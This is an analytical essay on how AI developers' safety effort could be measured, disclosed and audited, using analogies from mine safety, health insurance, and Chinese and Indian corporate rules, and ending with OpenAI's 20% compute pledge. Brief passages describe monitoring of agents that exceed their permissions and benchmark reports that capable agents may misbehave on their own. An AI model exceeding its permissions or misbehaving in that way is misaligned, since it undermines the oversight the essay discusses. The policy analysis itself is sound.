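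The experiment offers some support for the idea that competitors respond to each other's caution, which the models of commitment in the previous section rely on. It also suggests that recklessness may spread in the same way, so a developer that publishes an unusually low safety share might lead its rivals to lower theirs. But the members of every pair could see each other's choices, so we can't tell from the experiment whether visibility made the races safer or more dangerous.

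The comparison has other limits. Players saw each choice immediately and without error, but a safety budget would appear months later and might be wrong. No player could lose anything from the other's accident, so the experiment leaves out the fear of a shared catastrophe, which much of the theory depends on. A useful follow-up would hide the choices from half of the pairs and add a risk that both players share.

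### Mine safety records that were already public

Real companies have more than £2 at stake, and a US mine safety rule provides unusually clear evidence of how they respond to disclosure. Congress added the rule to the Dodd-Frank financial reform act after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must include their mines' safety violations in their annual and quarterly reports. US companies must also announce within four business days any imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards.

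The information was already public, because the federal mine safety agency had been publishing inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within a day. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues recognized in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017) that they could therefore separate the effect of making information more prominent from the effect of revealing it. The detailed estimates below come from their earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016).

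The study covers 2002 to 2013. It compares changes at mines belonging to 151 companies subject to the rule with changes at all other US mines, allowing for permanent differences between mines and for industry-wide trends. The analysis of violations includes 2,726 mines subject to the rule and 23,533 others. The analysis of injuries, which leaves out very small mines, includes 2,168 mines subject to the rule and 8,321 others.

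Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Christensen and colleagues counted an injury only if it killed or permanently disabled someone or kept them off work for at least a week. The affected mines averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. A 13% reduction is therefore about two fewer injuries a year for a company with 1,000 miners.

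The mines probably did become safer, but inspectors might instead have become more lenient once their decisions had larger consequences. Christensen and colleagues mention Jin and Leslie (2003), who found that restaurant inspectors were more likely to give scores just above a grade boundary when they knew customers would see the grade. Mine inspectors could have recorded serious violations as minor ones, which companies don't have to disclose. But minor violations fell too, and a death or a long absence from work is hard to hide.

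Another possibility is that the disaster itself frightened companies with public shareholders more than it frightened private owners. Christensen and colleagues checked this by looking at a 2006 mine safety law that also followed a fatal disaster but applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to that law in much the same way. This makes the disaster a less likely explanation, though it doesn't prove that the two groups would also have responded alike in 2010.

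The improvement came with a loss of productivity, as coal mines subject to the rule produced 7.1% less per hour of work than they otherwise would have. Labour costs were about 12.5% of revenue, so the loss was worth about 0.125 × 7.1%, or 0.9% of revenue. The abstract of the 2016 version and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* both give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, which makes the trade-off look much milder than it was.

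Repeating facts from a government website in financial reports could matter partly because the website listed mines separately, often under the name of a subsidiary, so an outsider had to do some work to find out how safe a whole company was. Financial reports add up the records of all the mines each company owns. Christensen and colleagues call these filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". Top managers also have to certify them, so they can't easily claim not to have known.

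Share prices fit this explanation. Before the rule, an imminent danger order on the website had no detectable effect on the owner's share price over five days. Once companies had to announce the orders themselves, the price fell by 0.7% on average. In a separate comparison over two days, a company's first announcement lowered its share price by 2.0% and later ones by 0.55%, as one would expect if investors had learned something new from the first. These estimates are less certain than the ones for injuries because several pass only a weak test of significance. Chicago Booth adds that mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in a company filing as when it appeared only on the website.

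This suggests that a fact about an AI developer can be public and still go unnoticed. A 244-page system card may contain everything a careful reader needs, but few investors will read it. If developers had to include a few comparable results from their safety reports in their financial filings, those results might influence developers more than the full reports do now, even though the filings would reveal nothing new. Such a rule would have the most effect on publicly traded developers.

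The study supports disclosing safety results much more strongly than disclosing safety budgets, because mine owners had to report violations that government inspectors had recorded but not what they spent on preventing accidents.

### Audited figures and voluntary forecasts

A published budget might do more good by keeping a developer's other statements honest, which is the confirmation effect described earlier. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar looked for this effect in corporate finance, where managers often forecast earnings that auditors later check. They used audit fees to measure how much verification a company paid for. They report that companies that committed to higher fees published forecasts that were more frequent, specific, timely, accurate and informative to investors. Share prices also reacted more strongly to these companies' forecasts.

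These are correlations, and a company with honest managers might well choose both a thorough audit and careful forecasts. Ball and colleagues found that the risk of being sued didn't seem to explain the pattern, but other differences between companies might.

The 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest US audit firms, provided a better test. Andersen failed after its work for the energy company Enron became a scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors. If better auditing makes managers' statements more credible, those clients should have started to publish more. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues found in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure* that they did, particularly by issuing forecasts more often. The clients hadn't chosen when to switch auditors, so the change is less likely to reflect a sudden decision to be more open. Still,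 companies with a disgraced auditor had an obvious reason to reassure investors and might have published more forecasts even if the new audits had been no better than the old ones.

Ball and colleagues warn against extending their result to other kinds of voluntary disclosure, especially non-financial ones. An earnings forecast is unusually easy to confirm because the audited accounts later report the actual earnings. A developer's promise to raise its safety share from 5% to 10% next year would be similarly easy to confirm if the audited share used the same definition. Most other claims in a safety report would be much harder to confirm.

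The companies in the study also chose how much to spend on auditing. A mandate might require the same basic check from every developer, but a developer that wanted readers to trust its report could still pay for a stricter audit, for example one in which the auditor interviews staff and traces individual projects. A mandate that required publication but no serious audit would probably provide little confirmation.

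### Health insurers and the share spent on care

Health insurers in the United States must report something closer to a safety share. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, they have to spend at least 80% of their premiums on medical care and on improving its quality, or 85% for plans sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short must pay its customers a rebate. The figure is known as the medical loss ratio and is roughly

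(medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

Suppose an insurer selling to individuals collects $100 million after taxes and fees, pays $77 million in claims and spends $1 million on improving quality. Its ratio is 78%, below the required 80%, so it owes a rebate of $2 million. It could reach 80% by cutting its premiums to $97.5 million, which would make insurance cheaper. It could also reach 80% without making insurance cheaper, by paying $2 million more in claims or describing $2 million of administrative costs as quality improvement.

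Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers by how far they were below the minimum when the rule took effect. Those further below it had larger increases in medical claims afterwards, almost enough to close the gap. Claims rose by about 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, while premiums didn't change. Insurers therefore met the minimum mainly by increasing their costs. Some of the extra money may have bought better care and some may have gone to higher prices for the same care, but both count equally toward the ratio.

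Classification has also been a problem. The US health department found that insurers disagreed widely about which expenses counted as quality improvement, and some included a share of overheads such as marketing and lobbying. In 2022 the department limited the category to expenses directly related to improving care. By then the rule had been in force for eleven years, and regulators already examined insurers' accounts and had a written definition of the category.

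AI developers would have similar options. A developer with a low safety share could do more safety work, pay more for the work it already does, or reclassify other work as safety work. It might also buy safety work from a company in the same group. An insurer that owns clinics can pay them generously and report the payments as medical claims while the profit stays in the group. Similarly, a developer that rents computing capacity from an affiliate could increase its safety spending by paying a high price for the capacity its safety team uses. Counting compute in physical units would prevent this method.

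### Chinese firms and the definition of research

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) estimated how much of a reported increase in Chinese companies' research spending was relabelling. China taxed the profits of certified high-technology firms at 15% instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a firm's research spending had to reach a minimum share of its sales, which from 2008 was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones.

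A firm just below the line could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more research. For example, a large firm with sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million would pay 7.5 million in tax if it reported 8 million of research, or 2.7% of sales. If it reported 9 million, it would reach 3% and pay only 4.5 million. Reporting 1 million more would save it 3 million in tax, whether or not it did any more research.

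Using tax records, Chen and colleagues found that unusually many firms reported research spending just above the line that applied to them. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, so a firm could relabel other administrative costs as research without changing its total. Firms' remaining administrative expenses dropped suddenly at the line, as they would if firms were relabelling. Chen and colleagues fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research spending.

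About three quarters of the reported spending was therefore real research, and some of it was new, so the policy changed what firms did and not just their accounts. Under the same model, doubling a firm's real research would raise its productivity by 9%. The percentages depend on the model, however, and the tax cut gave firms a stronger incentive than publication alone would give an AI developer.

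Counting only 76% of every reported figure to correct for relabelling would be unfair to honest firms. Suppose two developers each report $100 million of safety spending, but one really spent $100 million and the other spent $52 million and relabelled the rest. Counting $76 million for each would give the right average, but it would understate the first developer's spending by $24 million and overstate the second's by the same amount. As with other errors in the figure, a checked breakdown would help the honest developer most.

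### India's 2% rule and the firms already above it

China's rule rewarded firms for reaching a threshold, and some firms below it exaggerated their figures. In India, a similar threshold also affected firms that were already above it. The Companies Act of 2013 required larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes, such as education and public health. The requirement applied to any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. At first, a company that spent less could comply by explaining why in its annual report.

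*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) compared companies that the law covered with companies that fell below its size limits, before and after it took effect. Social spending rose among companies that had been spending less than 2%. But large companies that had been spending more than 2% reduced their spending, although the law set only a minimum.

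Some of this could be regression to the mean, since a company that has been unusually generous one year will often spend less the next. The law may also have given shareholders an official figure for how much was enough, which would make it harder for a manager to justify spending 4%. Or social spending may no longer have made a company stand out. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that companies that were already spending voluntarily cut back after the law and advertised more, apparently to make up for the lost signal.

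A similar response could leave AI developers' total safety effort unchanged or even reduce it. Suppose four developers have safety shares of 1%, 3%, 8% and 12%, and a government announces that 5% is the responsible minimum. If the first two rise to 5% and the others fall to 6% and 8%, the average stays at 6%. But if the most cautious developer is three times as large as each of the others, total safety spending falls by a sixth. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer or from the largest.

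A mandate that only required developers to publish their safety spending wouldn't set a minimum. But readers might treat the industry average as one, and shareholders could question a developer that spent well above it. The developer might then look for another way to show that it was careful, as companies in India did when they turned to advertising. It could use its safety reports, which would become more informative if outsiders could check the contents. Otherwise, the reports would become more like advertising.

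### Why some rules changed conduct and others changed labels

Comparing the four rules on what companies reported and who recorded it gives some idea of why the responses differed.

| Rule | What companies reported | Who recorded it | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mine safety | Violations and deaths | Mostly government inspectors | Fewer violations and injuries |
| US medical loss ratio | Share of premiums spent on care | The insurer | Higher medical claims; some overheads counted as quality improvement |
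| Chinese tax cut | Research as a share of sales | The company | More research, but 24% of the reported total relabelled |
| India's 2% rule | Social spending as a share of profit | The company | Increases below 2%, cuts by large companies above it |

Of the four groups, mine owners had the least control over their own figures. They could dispute an inspector's findings, but they couldn't reclassify a miner's injury as something else. They also had no threshold to reach, since fewer violations always looked better. In the other three cases, companies kept their own books and had a specific percentage to reach. Because the mining rule differs in both respects, the comparison can't show which matters more. The Chinese study does show clearly that the threshold mattered, because the suspicious drop in other expenses occurred right at that point.

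A law that required developers to publish a safety share would set no threshold, like the mining rule, and would leave the bookkeeping to the company, as in the other three cases. It might therefore produce some real increase in safety work and some relabelling, without the sudden jump that the Chinese tax cut produced. The proportion of relabelling would probably rise if other rules began to use the figure. For example, a government that bought AI only from developers spending at least $200 million a year on safety would create a threshold at that amount.

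### Few developers, rare disasters and no agreed category

Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13% fall in injuries because their data covered thousands of mines and many injuries. If researchers compared counts of serious AI incidents before and after a mandate, they would need about 425 incidents in the earlier period for a 13% fall to be just distinguishable from chance, assuming incidents happen independently. At ten incidents a year, they would need more than forty years of data on each side of the mandate. They would also have trouble finding a comparison group, because a mandate aimed at frontier developers might cover all of them, and any developers it left out would probably react to their rivals' figures.

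Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes and could be counted instead, much as violations are in mining. A developer could count how often its agents exceed their permissions during tests. But even in mining, as Christensen and colleagues note, experts disagree about how closely violations are linked to safety, and the study had to examine injuries separately. Nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to check whether minor incidents are linked to them. A developer could reduce its minor incidents every year while the chance of a disaster went up, perhaps because its models were becoming more capable.

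AI safety spending has no agreed definition, so relabelling other spending as safety is likely to be easier than it was to relabel spending in China or in American health insurance. Companies there stretched the definitions of research and medical care, even though accountants had used those definitions for years.

The small number of developers does make relabelling easier to detect. The Chinese tax authorities couldn't examine every project at thousands of companies, so firms could expect a modest amount of relabelling to go unnoticed. A regulator responsible for ten developers could send auditors to each one every year to trace the largest items to particular teams and computing jobs, and compare the results with the developer's safety reports.

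## How safety effort is measured

Before an auditor can measure a developer's safety effort, someone has to decide which teams and computing jobs count as safety work, and whether to measure them by money, headcount, compute or research output. The choice of measure can make the same developer's effort look very different, and any of these measures can rise without the models becoming safer.

### Money and headcount

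A measure based on spending includes everything a developer buys, from salaries and chips to outside reviews, and auditors already check spending. But company accounts don't usually sort it by purpose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, divides the spending of three developers into compute for research and development, other compute, staffing and everything else. It has no separate category for safety, and it couldn't separate out Anthropic's staffing costs with the available data.

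Safety spending can also rise without any increase in safety work. Epoch AI's totals include pay in shares, so if a developer's share price doubles, giving a new safety researcher the same number of shares costs twice as much. A developer that wanted a higher figure could also count part of its office rent and executives' salaries as safety spending.

Headcount avoids the problem of prices, but it needs a rule for people who split their time. If 300 people each spend 40% of their time on safety, the developer has 120 full-time equivalents but might report 300. It could also inflate the number by changing job titles. Even an honest headcount would leave out most of the work that AI agents do. Anthropic claims in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code isn't the same as more useful work, but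 if the multiple for useful work is even a quarter of that, a safety team of 100 people can do twice what it used to.

### Compute

Compute is easier to compare over time than money, because a developer can count it in hours of chip use, whatever the chips cost. But compute is a poor measure of work that depends on people. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly show how much effort goes into it.

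A compute figure for Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents would capture the automated checks but almost none of the human review. According to IT之家, the checks flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those, which may be the most important ones, reach a human reviewer.

Chips also differ in speed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes converting all chip-hours into those of a standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100, and publishing the conversion rates. Even after this conversion, an hour of chip time doesn't always produce the same amount of computation. Epoch AI notes that research experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Suppose safety experiments take up 5% of a developer's chip-hours but run at 20% of the chips' maximum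 speed, while everything else runs at 40%. Safety experiments then account for 2.6% of the computation. The developer could defensibly report either percentage, as long as it states which one it is using.

A developer could inflate its safety compute by running the same test ten times, or by reserving chips for a safety team that leaves them idle. Dean and Larsen would have developers report idle chips separately. In their example disclosure, 7% of compute is idle.

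### Research output

Papers and test scores should be better evidence than spending figures of what the money achieved. But to count safety papers, someone has to decide which ones are about safety. ETO, which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own definition because no authoritative one exists. Paper counts can also misrepresent the work done, since a developer can split one study into three papers and a team that fixes a dangerous flaw may publish nothing.

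A subtler problem with test scores is that a model's safety scores may reflect its general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they treated it as a general capability score. They checked how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, where a correlation of 100% means the same order and 0% means no relation.

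Two common measures of alignment, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general capabilities. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench looked much like another capability test. MT-Bench scores also had a 79.8% correlation with training compute. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

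Suppose a safety score normally rises by 2 points for each point of capability. A new model is 10 points more capable than the last one, and its safety score has risen from 60 to 78. The developer can truthfully announce an 18-point gain, but the usual rate would have produced 20, so the model is slightly less safe than expected for its capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, which would make this comparison easier.

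Ren and colleagues' result for alignment is narrower than it sounds, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure which answers people or AI graders prefer. A model could do well on both while being very dangerous. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, since the benchmark might measure nothing useful.

Later work has focused on agents, and it doesn't support a simple rule that more capable models get better safety scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than their general gains in capability would have predicted. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews 40 benchmarks, finds early signs that more capable models are easier to attack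 or more likely to misbehave on their own. If so, growing capability could cancel out the effect of real safety progress on the scores.

Part of the disagreement is about what a safety score should mean. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that one might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 cannot help anyone design a weapon. Yet GPT-5 might refuse a much larger share of dangerous requests. A developer can choose to score capability for harm or refusal rate, whichever looks better.

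A company can also choose among safety benchmarks that disagree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) mentions a comparison in which four agent-safety benchmarks agreed little about 12 models. In the paper's own tests, agents that completed fewer harmful tasks were no better at recognising harmless activity across the full set of models, though the relation between the two measures was unstable in smaller sets.

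In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of safety benchmarks were often unsure whether anyone used their work, and one had frequently found such benchmarks "quite lacking". Companies also run safety evaluations that don't use benchmarks, so counting benchmark results would miss some of their testing.

### Work that is hard to classify

A developer that has chosen a unit still has to decide which activities to count. The most important ones usually have more than one motive, and nobody can observe what the company would have done if it cared only about profit. This makes it hard to apply a rule that counts only what the company wouldn't have done in that case.

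Training is the largest of these activities. Epoch AI notes that further training after a model's initial training can improve its reasoning or stop it from helping with malicious requests. The same training often does both. For example, customers will pay more for an agent that follows instructions precisely, and such an agent is also less likely to delete the wrong files. Splitting the compute evenly between safety and capability would be arbitrary. When compute served both aims equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work in its own figures, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

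Tests before release are easier to classify. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is safety work, while testing how well it writes marketing copy is not. Hacking tests are less clear, because they measure an ability that worries regulators but is also useful to security companies. It would be reasonable to count a test as safety work if its result could delay or restrict the release under the developer's own safety framework. An auditor could check this against the framework's thresholds.

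Information security makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a model and remove its safeguards. It also protects trade secrets, and any company with secrets this valuable would pay for guards and encryption anyway. Security uses many staff and comparatively little compute, so counting it as safety might double a developer's safety spending in dollars and barely change its safety compute. Reporting it on a separate line would be better.

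Misuse classifiers are models that check customers' requests, or the answers to them, for signs of a dangerous purpose. Dean and Larsen count the compute for these classifiers separately from the compute that serves customers. In their illustration, the classifiers use 4% of the total and serving customers uses 19%. Another 2% serves customers in exchanges that the developer later uses for training. The separation seems right, because a developer could save money by switching the classifiers off and customers might not notice. But even a careless developer needs these classifiers if it has many customers.

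Monitoring of deployed models is also hard to classify as safety work. A system that detects agents exceeding their permissions will catch ordinary bugs and fraud too, and the data it collects can improve capabilities if the developer trains on it. One could count the cost of monitoring as safety work and the later training as capability work, which would at least require the developer to record when it started training on the data.

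The hardest case is safety research that also advances capability. A technique for making a model pursue its developer's intentions may also make it a better assistant. Dean and Larsen classify anything that improves capability as capability work, regardless of its effect on safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise would rather count some harmless work as capability work than fail to count real capability work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

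These rules are meant to slow AI development by limiting compute, and they make sense for that purpose. They work less well for judging how much a developer cares about safety. A developer whose safety research is very useful could appear to be doing hardly any, and might look better if it switched to methods with no commercial benefit. Work that uses little compute also matters for this judgment, because it includes most of what human reviewers do.

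### One developer, several safety shares

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. It uses 40 to serve customers and 50 for capability work, including 10 units of training that also make the model safer. Another 3 go to alignment research, which studies how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. The remaining 7 consist of 2 for evaluations and 5 for monitoring. The developer could report any of these safety shares without lying:

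| What counts as safety | Safety compute | Total it is divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 3 | 100 (all compute) | 3% |
| Alignment research, evaluations | 5 | 55 (research uses) | 9% |
| Alignment research, evaluations, monitoring | 10 | 100 (all compute) | 10% |
| All of these and the mixed training | 20 | 100 (all compute) | 20% |
| Alignment research, evaluations, mixed training | 15 | 55 (research uses) | 27% |

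The highest figure is nine times the lowest. Excluding monitoring lowers the highest figure, but excluding the 40 units that serve customers from the total raises it by more.

Requiring every developer to use the same definition would stop them from picking the most flattering one, but it wouldn't settle which developer does the most safety work, because the ranking depends on the definition. Suppose a second developer also uses 40 units for customers and 50 for capability work, but only 2 of those 50 make its model safer. It puts 6 units into alignment research, 1 into evaluations and 3 into monitoring. Its safety share is 6% on the narrow definition, twice the first developer's, but 12% on the broad one, compared with the first developer's 20%.

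Which developer is more careful depends on whether the first one's mixed training improves safety much, and choosing a definition can't settle that. A mandate could still require developers to publish each quantity separately. Readers who distrust mixed training could then exclude it, and developers who think theirs should count could explain why in their safety reports.

### Why equal spending can buy different amounts of safety

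Even two developers that reported identical quantities could be getting very different results. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes one plausible assumption about this explicit. In his model, half of the usual learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns from studying the models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share s, so that compared with a developer whose share is 5%, learning proceeds at

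0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Raising the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The formula is an assumption, not an estimate, but if returns do diminish like this, a developer that studies its deployed models carefully could learn more than a rival with twice its safety share.

AI agents could make the differences much larger. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The goal was to close a performance gap on the task, and the agents closed 97% of it. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

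At $500,000 a year each, the two researchers would have cost about $19,000 for that week. A spending figure would therefore be almost the same for both efforts. A headcount would include the two researchers but not the agents.

Anthropic chose the problem and reported the result itself. The problem also had a numerical score, which suits agents unusually well, whereas much of safety research consists of working out what to measure. The cost excludes whatever Anthropic spent on setting up the problem. The result therefore doesn't show that agents do safety research four times as well as people. Still, a developer that used agents well on even a small part of its research could get far more from the same budget than one that didn't.

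Monitoring also distorts comparisons, because it needs more compute as sales grow. Suppose the first developer in the example doubles the compute that serves customers from 40 units to 80, and monitoring doubles from 5 to 10. Leaving aside the mixed training, its safety compute grows by half, from 10 units to 15, and its safety share rises slightly, from 10% to 10.3%, with total compute now at 145 units. Yet the developer is checking each exchange no more closely than before and hasn't done any more research. The ratio of monitoring to customer use stays at 12.5% and would be a better guide to how closely the developer is watching.

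### How the Frascati Manual makes research countable

Governments faced a similar problem in comparing countries' research spending. Since 1963 they have relied on the *Frascati Manual*, which the OECD last revised in 2015. The manual defines research and development as creative and systematic work done to increase knowledge or find new applications for it. This definition is hardly more precise than "safety", but the manual adds five tests. The work must be novel, creative and systematic, its outcome must be uncertain, and others must be able to reproduce or use the results.

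An accountant can look for evidence of most of these criteria. Systematic work usually has a plan and a budget, and uncertain work tends to leave records of failed attempts. The manual also has rules for disputed cases. Building and testing a prototype counts as research, but making the finished product doesn't. For new drugs, trials before approval count, but later ones count only if they lead to further scientific or technological advances. People who spend only part of their time on research count as fractions of a full-time researcher.

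A definition of AI safety work could use this structure. A project might count if, before it began, the developer had written down which danger it addressed, how the work might reduce that danger and how the team would recognise success. For mixed training, the plan would need a measure of success other than general performance, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions. The 10 units in the example would count only if the developer had written such a plan before the training started. An auditor could use the plan to learn something about the training's purpose that the computing record alone doesn't show.

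The *Frascati Manual* would exclude routine testing and monitoring because they aren't novel. That makes sense for measuring research but not safety work, where repeating a known check every day may prevent more harm than inventing a new one. A safety standard would therefore need separate categories for research and routine protection, each with its own criteria for what counts.

A definition of safety spending would have to withstand more pressure than the *Frascati Manual* was designed for. Companies gain little by exaggerating in a statistical survey, but they stretched the definition of research when China offered a tax cut that depended on it. A developer could write a safety plan for every large training run just for show, so an auditor would have to check whether anyone used the plans to make decisions.

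### What outsiders can verify

A financial audit can confirm what a developer paid for chips and staff, but it can't divide the total by purpose unless the developer keeps records by purpose. Gan quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, in which the company says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's published estimate of how much research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

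Dean and Larsen describe the records a compute audit would need. For each research job, the developer would log who ran it, when, on which chips, with what code and data, and any further jobs it started. For each use of a finished model, the developer would log the customer or employee account, the model and the amount of text processed. The developer would also keep the text itself unless it had promised the customer not to. AI and human reviewers would then sort the research jobs into capability work and everything else, and an outside auditor would verify the result.

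They also suggest that developers publish descriptions of about 30 projects classified as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. This is a surprisingly strong check. If a share f of the supposedly harmless compute is really capability work, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

which is 96% if f is 10% and 79% if f is 5%. The calculation assumes that a reader would recognise a misclassified project from its description, which a developer could make difficult.

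Auditors must also rule out compute that is missing from the logs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats this as separate from checking the compute that auditors can see. A developer might rent chips through another company, or use a rival's publicly available model for its own research. Hidden capability work would make the developer's safety share look too high even if every log entry were correct.

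Monitoring chips and data centres can help with this. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Yonadav Shavit proposed one such scheme in 2023, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's account of the run.

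None of this technical evidence is enough to establish why the developer did the training. From the chips alone, an inspector couldn't distinguish a run that teaches a model to refuse bioweapon requests from one that teaches it to write in a bank's house style. With the code and data, the inspector usually could. But even these wouldn't show whether to count training that makes an agent follow instructions more closely as safety work, because the developer may want that result for both safety and commercial reasons.

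Evaluators working inside a developer could ask the people who approved a project what it was for, then compare their answers with the original plan and with what the developer did once it had the results. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It says they will monitor measures including how it allocates compute.

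How accurate these measurements must be depends on the question. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough against a developer determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that would be accurate enough to confirm their example of a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%, but far too imprecise to confirm an increase in alignment research from 3% to 5%.

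## What AI companies have said about their safety spending

Developers have published some figures for their safety effort without an agreed definition or an outside audit. Most come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures measure different things as shares of different totals, so a company that announces 20% isn't necessarily doing more than one that announces 6%.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

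The pledge sounds like a fifth of OpenAI's compute, but it refers only to compute that the company had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at about three times a year. Suppose its compute grew at that rate from 100 units in the first year, and it gave the team 20 units every year:

| Year | All compute | 20% of first-year compute | 20% of current compute |
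|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 540 |
| Total | 4,000 | 80 | 800 |

The team would get 2% of OpenAI's compute over the four years, and less than 1% in the last year. If OpenAI meant 20 units in total, spread over the four years, the team's share would be 0.5%. Someone who heard "20% of compute" and took it to mean the last column would expect at least ten times as much as OpenAI had promised.

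To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it the team used. The pledge gave only a percentage. Outside estimates of total compute are getting better. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute that OpenAI and four other developers use for research and for running their models. But even a perfect estimate of OpenAI's total wouldn't show how much the team received.

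Press reports in 2024 claimed that OpenAI wasn't meeting the pledge. Sutskever and Leike resigned that May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) recounts. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it, according to Mint. OpenAI had not strictly broken the pledge yet, because it had until July 2027 to provide the compute, but the pledge was much less believable once the team meant to use it no longer existed.

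### How the promise changed

On August 1, 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces the post. Altman presented this as a commitment OpenAI had already made, writing "as we said last july", but almost every part of the commitment had changed since then.

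The 2023 pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and the new one covered any safety work. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 units of compute in 2024 and used 10 for alignment research, 20 for tests before release, 90 for filtering customers' requests and 80 for monitoring its models. It would have used 20% of its compute for safety across the company, but only 1% for alignment research.

Altman also dropped the words "secured to date" and the four-year period, so his post can be read in two ways. If he meant 20% of all the compute OpenAI would have each year, the new promise was much larger than the old one, as the table shows. If he still meant 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, the commitment was still small, and OpenAI could now meet it with a much wider range of work.

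Windows Central's own article changed the promise again, reporting that OpenAI would allocate "up to 20%" of its computing resources to safety. This wording turns Altman's minimum into a maximum, so OpenAI could satisfy it by allocating 1%.

Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 were left. This was one former employee's estimate, and he gave no total to compare it with. Still, people who had worked with him could have contradicted it, while nobody outside OpenAI could have contradicted a claim about compute. He and Altman could both have been right, since OpenAI could have been using a great deal of compute for filters and monitoring while losing almost half of the people who worked on longer-term dangers.

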